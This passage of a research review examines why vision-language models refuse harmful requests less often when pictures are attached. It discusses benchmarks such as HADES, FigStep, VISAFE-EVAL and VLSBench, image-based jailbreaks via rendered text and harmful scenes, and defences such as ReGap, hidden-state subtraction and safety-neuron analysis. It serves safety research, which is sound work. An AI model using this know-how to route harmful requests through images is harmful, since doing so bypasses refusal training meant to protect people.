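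The text-only unsafe rate of 2.6% here is far below the 49.2% that Zou and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench when captions replaced the pictures. The rate may be lower here because the model was sent only the bland question, which would give it nothing harmful to answer. In that case, the difference between 2.6% and 31.4% would not represent a loss of safety. But ReGap's effect on the picture-based tests is also small in absolute terms, between 0 and 4.5 points.

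Li and colleagues tested each model with the instruction alone, with a blank picture and with the matching web picture. Their results indicate how much a perfect correction for displacement could achieve for the web pictures.

| Unsafe rate on HADES (%) | Text only | Blank picture | Web picture | Share of the rise that a blank picture causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 | 67 |
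| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 | 72 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 | 29 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 | 76 |

In LLaVA-1.5, about two-thirds of the loss comes from the mere presence of a picture. If closing the gap removed that effect completely and left the effect of content alone, it would restore about 67% of the lost safety. ReGap restores 39%, so it gets a little over halfway. The other third of the loss comes from what the picture shows, even though the words have already named the harm. In MiniGPT-4, content causes most of the rise, and displacement alone could explain much less. (GPT-4V, which Li and colleagues also tested, gave slightly fewer harmful answers with a blank picture than without one.)

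### Two other models and a rival method

Yang and colleagues also applied ReGap to ShareGPT4V, which they trained on a quarter of its usual data. Its unsafe rate fell from 47.2% to 36.4% on the web pictures and, unlike LLaVA's, also fell on FigStep, from 46.9% to 35.1%. Measured against the same text-only rates as before, ReGap recovered about 51% on the web pictures, 25% on FigStep and 7 to 18% on the three versions of MM-SafetyBench. The near-zero result on FigStep therefore doesn't hold for every model, and the difference between harm in words and harm in pictures is smaller here, though it remains.

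For MiniGPT-4, the average unsafe rate on HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, which is the largest improvement in the paper and also the hardest to interpret. Some training data were missing, so the researchers retrained the model on what was available. The retrained model's unsafe rate on the web pictures was 55.7%, compared with the 23.5% that Li and colleagues measured for the released version. It also couldn't follow instructions on MM-SafetyBench or FigStep. Yang and colleagues read its HADES answers to check that they were reasonable, but a model with these problems is still poor evidence of how intact models behave.

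Results for MoCa, a rival method from Huang and colleagues, cast doubt on whether the size of the gap is what matters. After every layer, MoCa multiplies each visual token by a learned vector and adds another, which lets training shift the visual tokens towards text. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's MIR only from 3.37 to 3.16. ReGap reached 2.27 after the caption stage. On the HADES web pictures, MoCa cut the unsafe rate to 50.8%, slightly lower than ReGap did, but on the altered pictures it made no difference. If distance alone controlled refusal, the method that reduced it more should have restored more refusal on both tests.

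### Where the penalty works and what it costs

Yang and colleagues tried the penalty in other places. The results are unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5 on HADES.

| Where the penalty applies | Web pictures (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Input to the backbone, caption stage | 52.0 | 63.2 |
| First three layers | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Last layer | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Fine-tuning stage | 67.0 | 65.2 |

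Only the penalty at the input worked well. Applying it during fine-tuning could make the model collapse and produce useless output. Using fewer of the 576 visual tokens in the penalty gave less protection.

These results would be more informative if Yang and colleagues had reported the distance each variant achieved. A penalty on the last layer may have failed because the projector was too far from that layer to reduce the distance there, in which case the result provides little evidence about displacement. If the distance did shrink and refusal still didn't return, the result would count against the view.

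ReGap slightly lowered the average score across ten tests of ordinary ability, from 47.1 to 46.5. (The paper prints these averages as 49.6 and 48.5, which don't match the scores beside them.) The largest loss was 2.6 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures. None of these tests measures over-refusal, so ReGap may still make a model refuse more harmless requests.

### Adding an encoder trained to resist altered pictures

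ReGap restored much more safety when Yang and colleagues combined it with SimCLIP or RobustCLIP, two versions of CLIP trained to produce similar vectors for a clean picture and a subtly altered copy of it.

| Average unsafe rate over the seven tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Alone | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| SimCLIP | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| RobustCLIP | 43.9 | 33.6 |
| CMRM | 45.2 | 40.5 |

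ReGap alone lowers the average by 5.6 points, and SimCLIP alone lowers it by 6.2. Together they lower it by 16.9, more than the sum of their separate effects. The difference is most striking on FigStep, where the reduction is 0.2 points with ReGap, 2.2 with SimCLIP and 15.0 with both.

Displacement doesn't obviously explain this, and FigStep has no subtle alterations for a robust encoder to resist. The combined models may read rendered text less well and so miss more of the requests. Yang and colleagues' ability scores are for ReGap without a new encoder, and they already show some loss in reading. Measuring how accurately the combined models transcribe FigStep's pictures would settle whether they refuse the requests or fail to read them.

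Yang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the combinations make the model as safe as a text-only one. The best average is 33.5%, compared with 12.4% for text only, so the combination recovers about 44% of the loss.

### Subtracting the effect of a picture

A more direct test removes the displacement from the hidden states without retraining the model. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) did this in LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. They tested an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, for 15 combinations in total.

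For each request, they subtracted the hidden state without a picture from the hidden state with a harmless picture. In all 15 combinations, the resulting shift for every request pointed at least roughly the same way as the average shift. Pictures meant to defeat safety training shifted the hidden state in a similar direction to harmless ones, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99 between the two average shifts. The direction therefore mostly reflects the presence of a picture, as the displacement view predicts.

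To remove the shift from a hidden state $h$, they subtracted a vector along the average direction $d$, which has length 1:

$$\tilde h = h - \lVert \Delta(x) \rVert\, d$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the shift that a harmless picture causes for request $x$. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for the text alone and (4, 5) with the test picture. If a harmless picture causes a shift of length 5 and $d$ = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting 5$d$ = (3, 4) gives a corrected state of (1, 1). This differs from the text-only state by only (0, 1), which is specific to the test picture.

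Yin and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused as text, so the refusal rate without a picture is 100%. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the picture lowered the rate to 15.9%, and the subtraction raised it to 61.9%, recovering 55% of the loss. Across the 15 combinations, the subtraction raised refusal by an average of 41 points. The gains were 6 to 29 points in the early layers and 54 to 79 points in the late ones.

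Any large change to a hidden state might disrupt a model enough to alter its answers, so the researchers also subtracted random vectors of the same length. This left refusal almost unchanged. Subtracting the picture direction raised refusal significantly more than subtracting a random one in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after correcting for 15 comparisons, which is good evidence that the direction matters. A stricter control would use a direction along which hidden states vary, such as the shuffled-label direction that Suresh and colleagues planned.

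### How firm the recovery is

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In three runs on the same layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports refusal rates of 61.9%, 34.9% and 32.5% after the subtraction. The run with 34.9% covers all 15 combinations, and the average gain across them is 22 points rather than 41. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower figures to including requests they had used to compute the direction, but those requests should have made the method look better.

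The researchers also counted refusals by looking for typical phrases at the start of an answer. When they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge the answers instead, the average gain shrank to 8 points. By this measure, the models with pictures had already declined 81 to 95% of the requests, often by deflecting them without a standard phrase, so there were few lost refusals to restore.

Another result does not fit well with the displacement view, which predicts that subtracting more than the full shift should not increase refusal further. In a test with 40 requests, refusal was 10.0% with no subtraction, 32.5% after subtracting the full shift once, and 72.5% after subtracting twice the shift, which moves the state well past its text-only position. The direction thus seems to promote refusal in its own right, and part of the recovery may come from that effect rather than from returning the state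 to its text-only position.

A direction that promotes refusal would also fit the finding by Zou and colleagues that pictures shift hidden states towards "safe". Yin and colleagues compared the picture direction with one computed from text requests that the models refused or answered. The cosine similarity was positive in all 15 combinations and averaged 0.35. The text direction must point from refusing to answering for the paper's results to make sense, although its definition leaves this unclear. A picture would then change a hidden state in some of the same ways as a harmless request does.

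The audit also found recovery on tests where ReGap achieved little.

| Refusal rate over all 15 combinations (%) | With picture | Shift removed | Random vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 40.9 | 65.5 | 40.9 |
| HADES | 31.3 | 51.5 | 30.3 |
| JailBreakV | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 4.6 | 22.0 | 3.2 |

Refusal on FigStep rose by almost 25 points, which seems to contradict ReGap's result for LLaVA-1.5, but the rise may not reflect restored safety. FigStep's typed prompt is harmless and refers to a picture, so a "refusal" without the picture may only be an apology for not seeing one. Subtracting the direction for "a picture is present" could bring back that apology, and a search for refusal phrases would count it as a refusal.

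The models' scores on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, are some evidence against this explanation. After the subtraction, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 68 to 70% of the English questions correctly, compared with 33% without the pictures, so it could still use them. However, the accuracies for the picture direction and the text-based direction are identical in all 30 comparisons in the paper. Two directions this different would almost never give identical results, so the researchers may have mistakenly applied the same one both times.

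### Telling the model to ignore the picture

Yin and colleagues compared the subtraction with a written instruction to ignore the image, which they worded both plainly and emphatically. The effect varied widely between models.

| Refusal rate (%) | With picture | Plain instruction | Emphatic instruction | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, middle layer | 15.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 34.9 |
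| LLaVA-1.5-13B, middle layer | 21.5 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, middle layer | 32.3 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, middle layer | 20.8 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 35.4 |
| Pixtral-12B, middle layer | 18.8 | 20.8 | 81.2 | 79.2 |

The instruction had little effect in LLaVA-1.5 but worked better than the subtraction in Qwen2.5-VL. In Pixtral, only the emphatic wording helped. Across all 15 combinations, it raised refusal by an average of 27 points, compared with 22 for the subtraction in the same run.

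An emphatic instruction may just make a model more cautious, and the audit included no harmless look-alike requests to test this. Still, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral began to refuse again with all the visual tokens present, so an image in the sequence doesn't necessarily prevent refusal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the emphatic instruction increased the hidden state's distance from its text-only position from 20.1 to 24.1, while refusals rose by only four of 63 requests, too few to show that greater distance and more refusal can occur together.

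## Whether models miss the harm in a picture or fail to act on it

ReGap moved visual tokens closer to text, but in LLaVA-1.5 it did little to restore refusals when the harm was only in the picture. A model may miss the harm in such requests, or it may recognise it and answer anyway, as several video models seemed to do in *V-DEAL*. To tell these failures apart, researchers have to measure separately whether a model can name what a picture shows, judge that it is harmful, and refuse a request that depends on it.

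### Naming a harmful concept and judging it

Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, measured how well eight models name unsafe concepts in pictures and judge whether they are unsafe. Their dataset, UnsafeConcepts, has 1,567 pictures of 75 concepts, including assault, cyberbullying and the Confederate flag. They took the concepts from the written definitions of an older dataset and used CLIP to find the 50 closest pictures for each. Three experts then removed more than half of the pictures because they didn't clearly show the concept.

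In the naming test, each model had to choose which of four concepts a picture showed. A third of all responses named no option, often because the model refused. Among the remaining responses, five of the eight models, including LLaVA-7B and GPT-4V, were correct 90 to 97% of the time. The other three scored between 45% and 61%, apparently because the wrong options distracted them.

In the judging test, each model answered five general questions about a picture, such as whether it was safe to view on social media. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about an imagined picture whose concept they named in words. LLaVA-7B had named 93% of the pictured concepts correctly, but it judged only 37% of the pictures unsafe. When the question named the concept, it judged 95% unsafe. Of the eight models, GPT-4V judged pictures best, but it got only about 70% right.

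The naming test is easier than the judging test, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that the models see the harm and misjudge it. All four options are unsafe concepts from different categories, so a model can choose "Confederate flag" by ruling out three unrelated answers. When LLaVA-7B had to say whether a picture of that flag was safe for social media, it called it the national flag of the United States. It failed to recognise the picture, but it could still have chosen the right name from four options. CLIP also selected the candidate pictures, which favours pictures that a model with a CLIP encoder can identify.

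The words convey the harm more clearly than the pictures do. The word "cyberbullying" already labels the behaviour as harmful, while a picture of it may show a person at a laptop with an insult on the screen. When LLaVA-7B described one such picture, it mentioned the person and the laptop but not the insult. Some of the concepts that models most often misjudged in pictures, such as the Illuminati and the flat Earth theory, may not look harmful to a person either.

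Qu and colleagues also asked three models more specific questions. For each concept, they wrote one about a harmful use of the picture and one about an acceptable use. The table shows how often the models judged the content unsafe or inappropriate. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Judged unsafe or inappropriate (%) | General question | Harmful use | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
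| LLaVA-7B, picture | 37.3 | 95.0 | 73.8 |
| LLaVA-7B, concept in words | 94.5 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, picture | 52.1 | 88.3 | 66.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, concept in words | 85.2 | 98.1 | 67.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, picture | 42.4 | 90.8 | 60.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, concept in words | 93.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 |

The gap between pictures and words almost disappears when the question describes a harmful use. But questions about an acceptable use also made the models reject far more pictures than the general question did, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that they had recognised the harm all along and only needed a prompt to consider it. For the Confederate flag, the acceptable use was a documentary about "extremist movements and their symbols", and LLaVA-7B may have reacted more to this mention of extremism than to the picture. The models still rejected pictures 21 to 31 points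 more often for harmful uses than for acceptable ones, so they didn't simply answer no to every detailed question.

The presence of a picture alone can't explain the 57-point gap between the word and picture conditions in LLaVA-7B, because the researchers attached a blank picture when the concept was in words. The model could still judge harm from words with the blank picture attached. Yet on VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 57% of harmful written requests when a blank picture was attached. The two tests use different material, but together they suggest that a blank picture interferes with refusing more than with judging.

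### Ten models and 24 kinds of input

Calling a picture safe for social media differs from helping someone do harm. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* measures refusal directly in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six are adapted models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. The other four are natively multimodal models, namely Gemma-4-31B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Qwen3.5-9B and the variant of Qwen3.5-9B that writes out its reasoning before answering.

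The researchers built a test set called VISAFE-EVAL from 472 harmful intents. They combined each intent with eight image conditions:

- no picture, a blank picture, or random noise
- an unrelated harmless photograph
- a picture of a harmful scene
- the harmful request as rendered text, in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster

Each of these came with three kinds of question. The first stated the harmful request in words, the second was harmless and unrelated to the picture, and the third was a fixed, neutral request stating that the picture showed an activity and asking for the steps. This gives 24 combinations and about 11,300 inputs per model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

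| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful words, no picture | Harmful words, blank picture | Harmful words, harmful scene | Neutral request, harmful scene | Neutral request, rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (adapted) | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (adapted) | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (adapted) | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (native) | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
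| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking (native) | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B (native) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (native) | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the words were harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of requests in every image condition. A blank picture changed refusal by between −7 and +10 points, with an average close to zero, whereas refusal collapsed in LLaVA-1.5. The test included only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so it started from firm refusals that a small disturbance might not overturn. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5-7B had also refused nearly all of VLSafe without a picture. More likely, the newer models had some safety training with pictures present, or a visual training stage that did less damage to refusal. Either way, the blank-picture effect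 seems to be specific to certain models.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the main exception. Its refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful scene, but was 90.9% with a harmless photograph. The content of the picture must therefore have mattered, and a picture of the harm made the model more likely to answer harmful text. For about half of the requests it newly answered, the model referred to the picture before complying.

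A weaker form of the same pattern appears across the whole set. Nine of the ten models refused harmful words less often with a matching harmful scene than with an unrelated photograph, and Gemma refused equally often with both. This may be because a matching scene makes the request coherent and easier to answer, while an unrelated photograph makes it confusing. The judge counted vague non-answers as refusals, so confused replies would raise the refusal rate for the unrelated photograph.

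### When refusing is the wrong answer

Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time when a harmless question accompanied a harmful picture. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that harmful pictures alone rarely cause refusal and that the safety mechanism responds mostly to the text. For example, a model asked for the capital of Peru alongside an unrelated picture of a knife fight should name the capital. Refusing would be over-refusal, so a low refusal rate here is good behaviour.

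The models also refused these questions 2 to 37% of the time when the photograph was harmless. Subtracting those rates leaves an effect of harmful content that ranges from −2 to +16 percentage points and averages about 4. So harmful scenes made the models slightly more likely to refuse unrelated questions, but this can't show whether they would refuse when the question depended on the picture.

The neutral request is the fairer test because a model has to use the picture to list the steps of the activity, and the typed words contain nothing harmful. With this request, refusal of harmful scenes ranged from 10% in GLM-4.1V to 93% in Qwen3.5-9B and averaged about 65%. Four models refused 88% or more. Refusal in those four can't depend only on the typed words, since they were the same neutral sentence every time.

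Qwen3.5-9B's refusals depended heavily on the text that accompanied the picture. It refused 10.6% of the pictures with harmful rendered text when they came with an unrelated harmless question, about the same rate as for a harmless photograph. It refused all of them when they came with the neutral request, which made the rendered text relevant.

The 65% average needs to be read with care for two reasons. First, the paper gives no refusal rate for the neutral request with harmless photographs. Some photographs don't show an activity, and a model might decline to invent steps for them. Second, the judge had only two labels, and its instructions reserved "comply" for answers with substantive harmful content. If a model mistakes a break-in for a home repair and explains how to fix a window, it has neither refused nor given harmful help, so the judge could have used either label.

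The gap between harmful scenes and rendered text (65% against 88% on average) doesn't show whether models miss the harm or fail to act on it. Rendered text states the whole request, while a scene for the same intent may show only part of it, such as a pile of banknotes for money laundering, so even a person might not know what to refuse. The comparison lacks a control that pairs a written description of each scene with the same neutral request. If models refused the description much more often than the scene, information was lost between the picture and the backbone. If they refused both equally, the scene contained less harm than the rendered text.

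The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B behaved almost identically with harmful words and with harmless questions, but on harmful scenes with the neutral request, the reasoning version refused 50.8% and the ordinary one 93.4%. The two probably perceive pictures about equally well, since they are variants of one model. If so, the gap of about 40 points comes from what happens after perception. Reasoning might, for instance, lead the model to a harmless interpretation of the scene, but nobody has checked this by reading the reasoning.

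### How to search for a safety neuron

To find out why words and pictures differ, the researchers looked inside the backbones. A neuron, in their sense, is a single number that one component of one layer computes, which they read at the last input token. Each model has about a million candidates. Their search for the ones that cause refusal works as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, and discard everything else. Labelling by behaviour keeps the search from simply finding neurons that respond to weapons.
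2. Train a simple classifier (a probe) on the neurons in each component, and score each neuron by how differently it behaves in the two groups. This leaves about 2,000 candidates, of which at most 500 go on to the next step.
3. Replace one candidate's value with its average over harmless requests, as if the request had looked harmless to that neuron. Measure how much this lowers the probability that the answer starts like a refusal. This step is called patching.
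4. Do the same to 300 control neurons, and keep only candidates whose effect clearly exceeds theirs.
5. Silence all the confirmed neurons by holding them at their harmless averages, then repeat the search. Two more rounds can reveal backup neurons that take over when others stop working.

In step 2, the score is the difference between the neuron's two averages divided by its typical spread. A neuron that averages 2.0 on refused requests and 0.5 on answered ones, with a spread of 0.5, scores 3. In step 4, the test for neuron $n$ is

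$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average drop in refusal probability over 250 harmful requests, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same drop for the controls. If patching a neuron lowers the probability by 0.03, and the controls average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.005, then $Z_n = 5.8$. The researchers also corrected for testing hundreds of neurons at once.

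The text dataset contains 900 harmful and 900 harmless written requests. A second, newly built dataset, VISAFE-DETECT, contains 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, all paired with the neutral request. About 86% of the harmful pictures are real photographs.

The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model for text, 88 on average, but only 0 to 9 for pictures. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on held-out written requests and by 2 to 21 points on a separate collection, while general ability barely changed. Silencing the picture neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the same dataset, in the eight models that had any. The effect nearly vanished on VISAFE-EVAL, whose pictures come from other sources. The researchers conclude that the picture neurons respond to peculiarities of the pictures used to find them. This is plausible because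 one source supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in that set.

The same interventions on VISAFE-EVAL show how far the two kinds of refusal overlap.

| Change in refusal on VISAFE-EVAL (points) | Text neurons silenced, harmful words | Text neurons silenced, harmful scene with neutral request | Picture neurons silenced, harmful scene with neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −72.0 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
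| Qwen3-VL-2B | −87.0 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −11.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | −48.9 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.0 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −26.7 | −26.4 | None found |

The name "text neurons" is misleading because these neurons also help models refuse harmful scenes. Silencing them cut refusal of such scenes by about 20 points on average across the ten models, and in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B it cut refusal of scenes more than refusal of harmful words. In these models, pictures can therefore trigger at least part of the refusal mechanism learned from text, though less dependably than words do. This is a more hopeful answer to the title question of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* than the paper's emphasis on asymmetry suggests.

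In some models, the text neurons control the wording of a refusal more than whether the model refuses. The researchers compared the drop in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, with the drop in stock phrases such as "I cannot". In the two Qwen3.5 models, refusals of harmful written requests dropped only about a tenth as much as stock phrases did, so these models mostly kept refusing in other words. In the other eight models, the ratio was between 0.37 and 1.88, which indicates that the neurons affect the decision to refuse.

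### Whether the search favours text

The researchers tried to be fair to pictures by using the same confirmation test for pictures and text, and by searching four kinds of component for pictures but three for text. The extra kind supplied 6 of the 40 picture neurons, so it made little difference.

Other parts of the method could still favour text. Patching measures only whether the answer *starts* like a refusal. A model responding to a picture may describe the scene first and refuse a sentence later, and patching would show no effect for a neuron that causes this kind of refusal. The test also identifies only neurons that have a noticeable effect on their own, so it could miss a thousand neurons that each contribute a little to visual refusal but together decide the outcome.

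Another problem is that GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures in VISAFE-DETECT. With so few refusals to analyze, its count of zero is uninformative. Gemma's result is harder to dismiss because the model used refusal phrases for over 90% of those pictures, yet the search found 123 neurons for text and none for pictures.

In Qwen2.5-VL, silencing the only picture neuron lowered refusal on the detection pictures by 40 points, almost twice the drop on held-out text from silencing all 105 text neurons. The effect didn't carry over to new pictures, so the neuron isn't a general detector of visual harm. Still, refusal for one family of pictures can evidently depend on a single neuron rather than being spread across many, and other families may depend on different neurons.

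### Five directions or fifty

The researchers also computed the directions in the hidden states that best separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, since a direction can combine many neurons. They then removed these directions from the hidden states, much as Saini and colleagues removed text directions from visual tokens.

They report that about five directions capture safety for text, while pictures need at least 50. The detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL, the only model for which they also removed random directions, don't match this pattern.

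| Directions removed | Text: change in refusal (points) | Text: random directions | Pictures: change in refusal (points) | Pictures: random directions | Pictures: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

For text, the effect levels off after five directions because it is so small. Removing those five lowers refusal by 5 points, so nearly all of the model's refusal of written requests must depend on something else. For pictures, removing one direction lowers refusal by 30 points, 25 more than removing a random direction does. Removing 50 lowers it by 28 points more than removing 50 random directions does, so almost all of the apparent growth between one direction and 50 also occurs with random directions. In this model,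 the data therefore fit a visual refusal signal with one strong direction at least as well as a signal spread over 50.

In three other models, the effect does grow with more directions. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect for pictures rises from 7 points with five directions to 42 with 50. But without random directions for comparison, it is unclear how much of this is general damage, so the contrast between five and 50 directions is much weaker evidence than the neuron counts.

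Even if visual safety is diffuse, that is weak evidence that models miss the harm. The researchers use "diffuse" to mean spread over many neurons, not absent, and the refusal rates support this. Visual harm may look spread out simply because pictures vary more than sentences do. The researchers can't tell whether this is the cause, because they didn't measure how many directions an ordinary visual distinction needs, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes. They also didn't examine the encoder, the projector or how attention carries information from the picture to the answer.

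Because of this diffuseness, a defence that monitors or strengthens a few neurons may work for text but fail for pictures. Training could still improve refusal of harmful pictures, because it changes millions of weights at once and doesn't depend on finding a small set of neurons.

### Adapted and natively multimodal models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that natively multimodal models are not consistently better at refusing harmful pictures than models built by attaching an encoder to a finished language model. This suggests that attaching the encoder is not the main cause of weak refusal on pictures.

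| | Six adapted models | Four native models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmful scene with neutral request: average (%) | 68 | 61 |
| Refusal, harmful scene with neutral request: range (%) | 55–89 | 10–93 |
| Refusal, rendered text with neutral request: average (%) | 87 | 89 |
| Text neurons | 48–105 | 51–130 |
| Picture neurons | 1–9 | 0–9 |

The native group contains both the best and the worst model on harmful scenes, so the averages mean little. It consists of only three models and a variant. The models in each group also differ from those in the others in size, developer and safety training. A fair comparison would require training one model each way on the same data, followed by the same safety training.

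The researchers say that their results hold for both groups. That is right for the neuron counts but not yet known for the directions, because all four models with results for pictures are adapted Qwen models. The one native model in that analysis, GLM-4.1V, refused too few pictures to measure.

### Rendered text as the strongest and the weakest case

All ten models refused rendered text more often than harmful scenes when the request was neutral. But Balaji and colleagues found that text unlearning failed on rendered text. After unlearning, their three models answered most of a varied set of rendered requests without a refusal phrase. In the ECSO experiments, LLaVA-1.5 had also given far more unsafe answers to rendered text than to generated pictures.

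Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. On VISAFE-EVAL, models refused an average of 93% of typed requests, 88% of rendered text with the neutral request, and 65% of harmful scenes. Balaji and colleagues compared rendered text with other rendered text and with typed requests, but never with scenes, so their results don't contradict this order.

The remaining explanations are inferences, since no study has tested them against each other. Refusal rates and unsafe rates can rank the same pictures differently. For example, a model might refuse 80 of 100 rendered requests and answer the other 20 harmfully. Given 100 scenes for the same intents, it might refuse 50, misunderstand 40 and give harmless advice, and answer 10 harmfully. Rendered text would then have both the higher refusal rate and the higher unsafe rate. Such misunderstandings probably explain much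 of LLaVA-1.5's pattern, because that model often missed the point of generated pictures but could read and answer written requests.

LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS are also years older than most of the ten models, and they had little or no training in refusing what they read in a picture. In a newer model that reads text fluently, rendered words may produce hidden states close enough to those of typed words to trigger the same refusal. Older models may read well enough to answer but not well enough to trigger that refusal. The newer models' developers may also have trained them on pictures of harmful text, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Refusal rates alone don't show whether a newer model refuses because it reads better or because it was trained on such pictures.

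Finally, VISAFE-EVAL changes the lettering of its rendered text but keeps the words. When the typed words were harmful, switching among plain type, handwriting and poster changed refusal by at most 4 points in every model. The 11 kinds of picture that Balaji and colleagues made also differ in wording, framing and language, and such changes can weaken refusal of typed requests too. Their test had no typed versions of the same requests, so some of the failures they attribute to the visual form may come from the wording. Sending each request to the unlearned models as typed text would show how many.

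## Whether safety training that includes pictures closes the gap

Developers can also include harmful pictures in safety training, so that a model learns from examples of refusing pictures as well as text. If refusal fails on pictures mainly because safety training left them out, this should fix most of the problem. In early comparisons, training on text alone did about as well on the usual safety tests, but many of those tests had a flaw that hid the difference.

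### Questions that give the harm away

The flaw is benchmark leakage, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call "visual safety information leakage". A test pair leaks when the text of the question already states the harm that the picture shows. In one of their examples, a gambling scene comes with a question that mentions an "online gambling site". A model can refuse this request without using the picture at all. If $J$ is a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, an unsafe pair of text $T$ and picture $I$ leaks when

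$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

Hu and colleagues applied this definition to four safety tests, with the classifier Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision as the main judge. In VLSafe, it classified 91.35% of the pairs as harmful, and for 91.08% it also classified the text alone as harmful, a difference of about three pairs out of 1,110. The difference was also below one percentage point in the other three tests.

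These small differences are weaker evidence than they seem. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same classifier on unsafe pictures and reported an F1 score of only 17.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of unsafe pictures that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A judge that misses harm in pictures would show almost no difference on any test, whether or not the test leaks. Hu and colleagues also ran the check with GPT-4o, which is probably a better judge of pictures.

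The stronger evidence comes from training. Hu and colleagues trained the same models for safety with either text alone or pictures and text, and both methods raised most scores on the older tests above 90%. They then built a test without the leak to see whether the two methods would still score similarly.

### A test without the leak

VLSBench has 2,241 pairs of pictures and questions. Hu and colleagues made them as follows:

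1. Language models write harmful questions, some about a list of harmful objects and situations and some about existing pictures.
2. GPT-4o rewrites each question so that it no longer names the harm, and discards rewrites that still leak or have lost the original meaning.
3. For questions that began without a picture, an image generator makes one from a description. Another model checks it and asks for a new version if it doesn't match.
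4. GPT-4o removes pairs that don't fit together or are harmless, and the researchers review the rest by hand.

In one finished pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes, and the question asks about getting "fast results with this equipment". GPT-4o judges the answers, and an answer counts as safe if it refuses or warns about the danger.

| Safe answers (%) | VLSafe | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
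| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 25.3 | 50.6 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on text | 99.6 | 96.4 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on pictures and text | 96.0 | 99.2 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, reinforcement learning on pictures and text | 99.7 | 96.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 77.5 | 87.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned on text | 99.9 | 98.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned on pictures and text | 99.2 | 100.0 | 78.4 |

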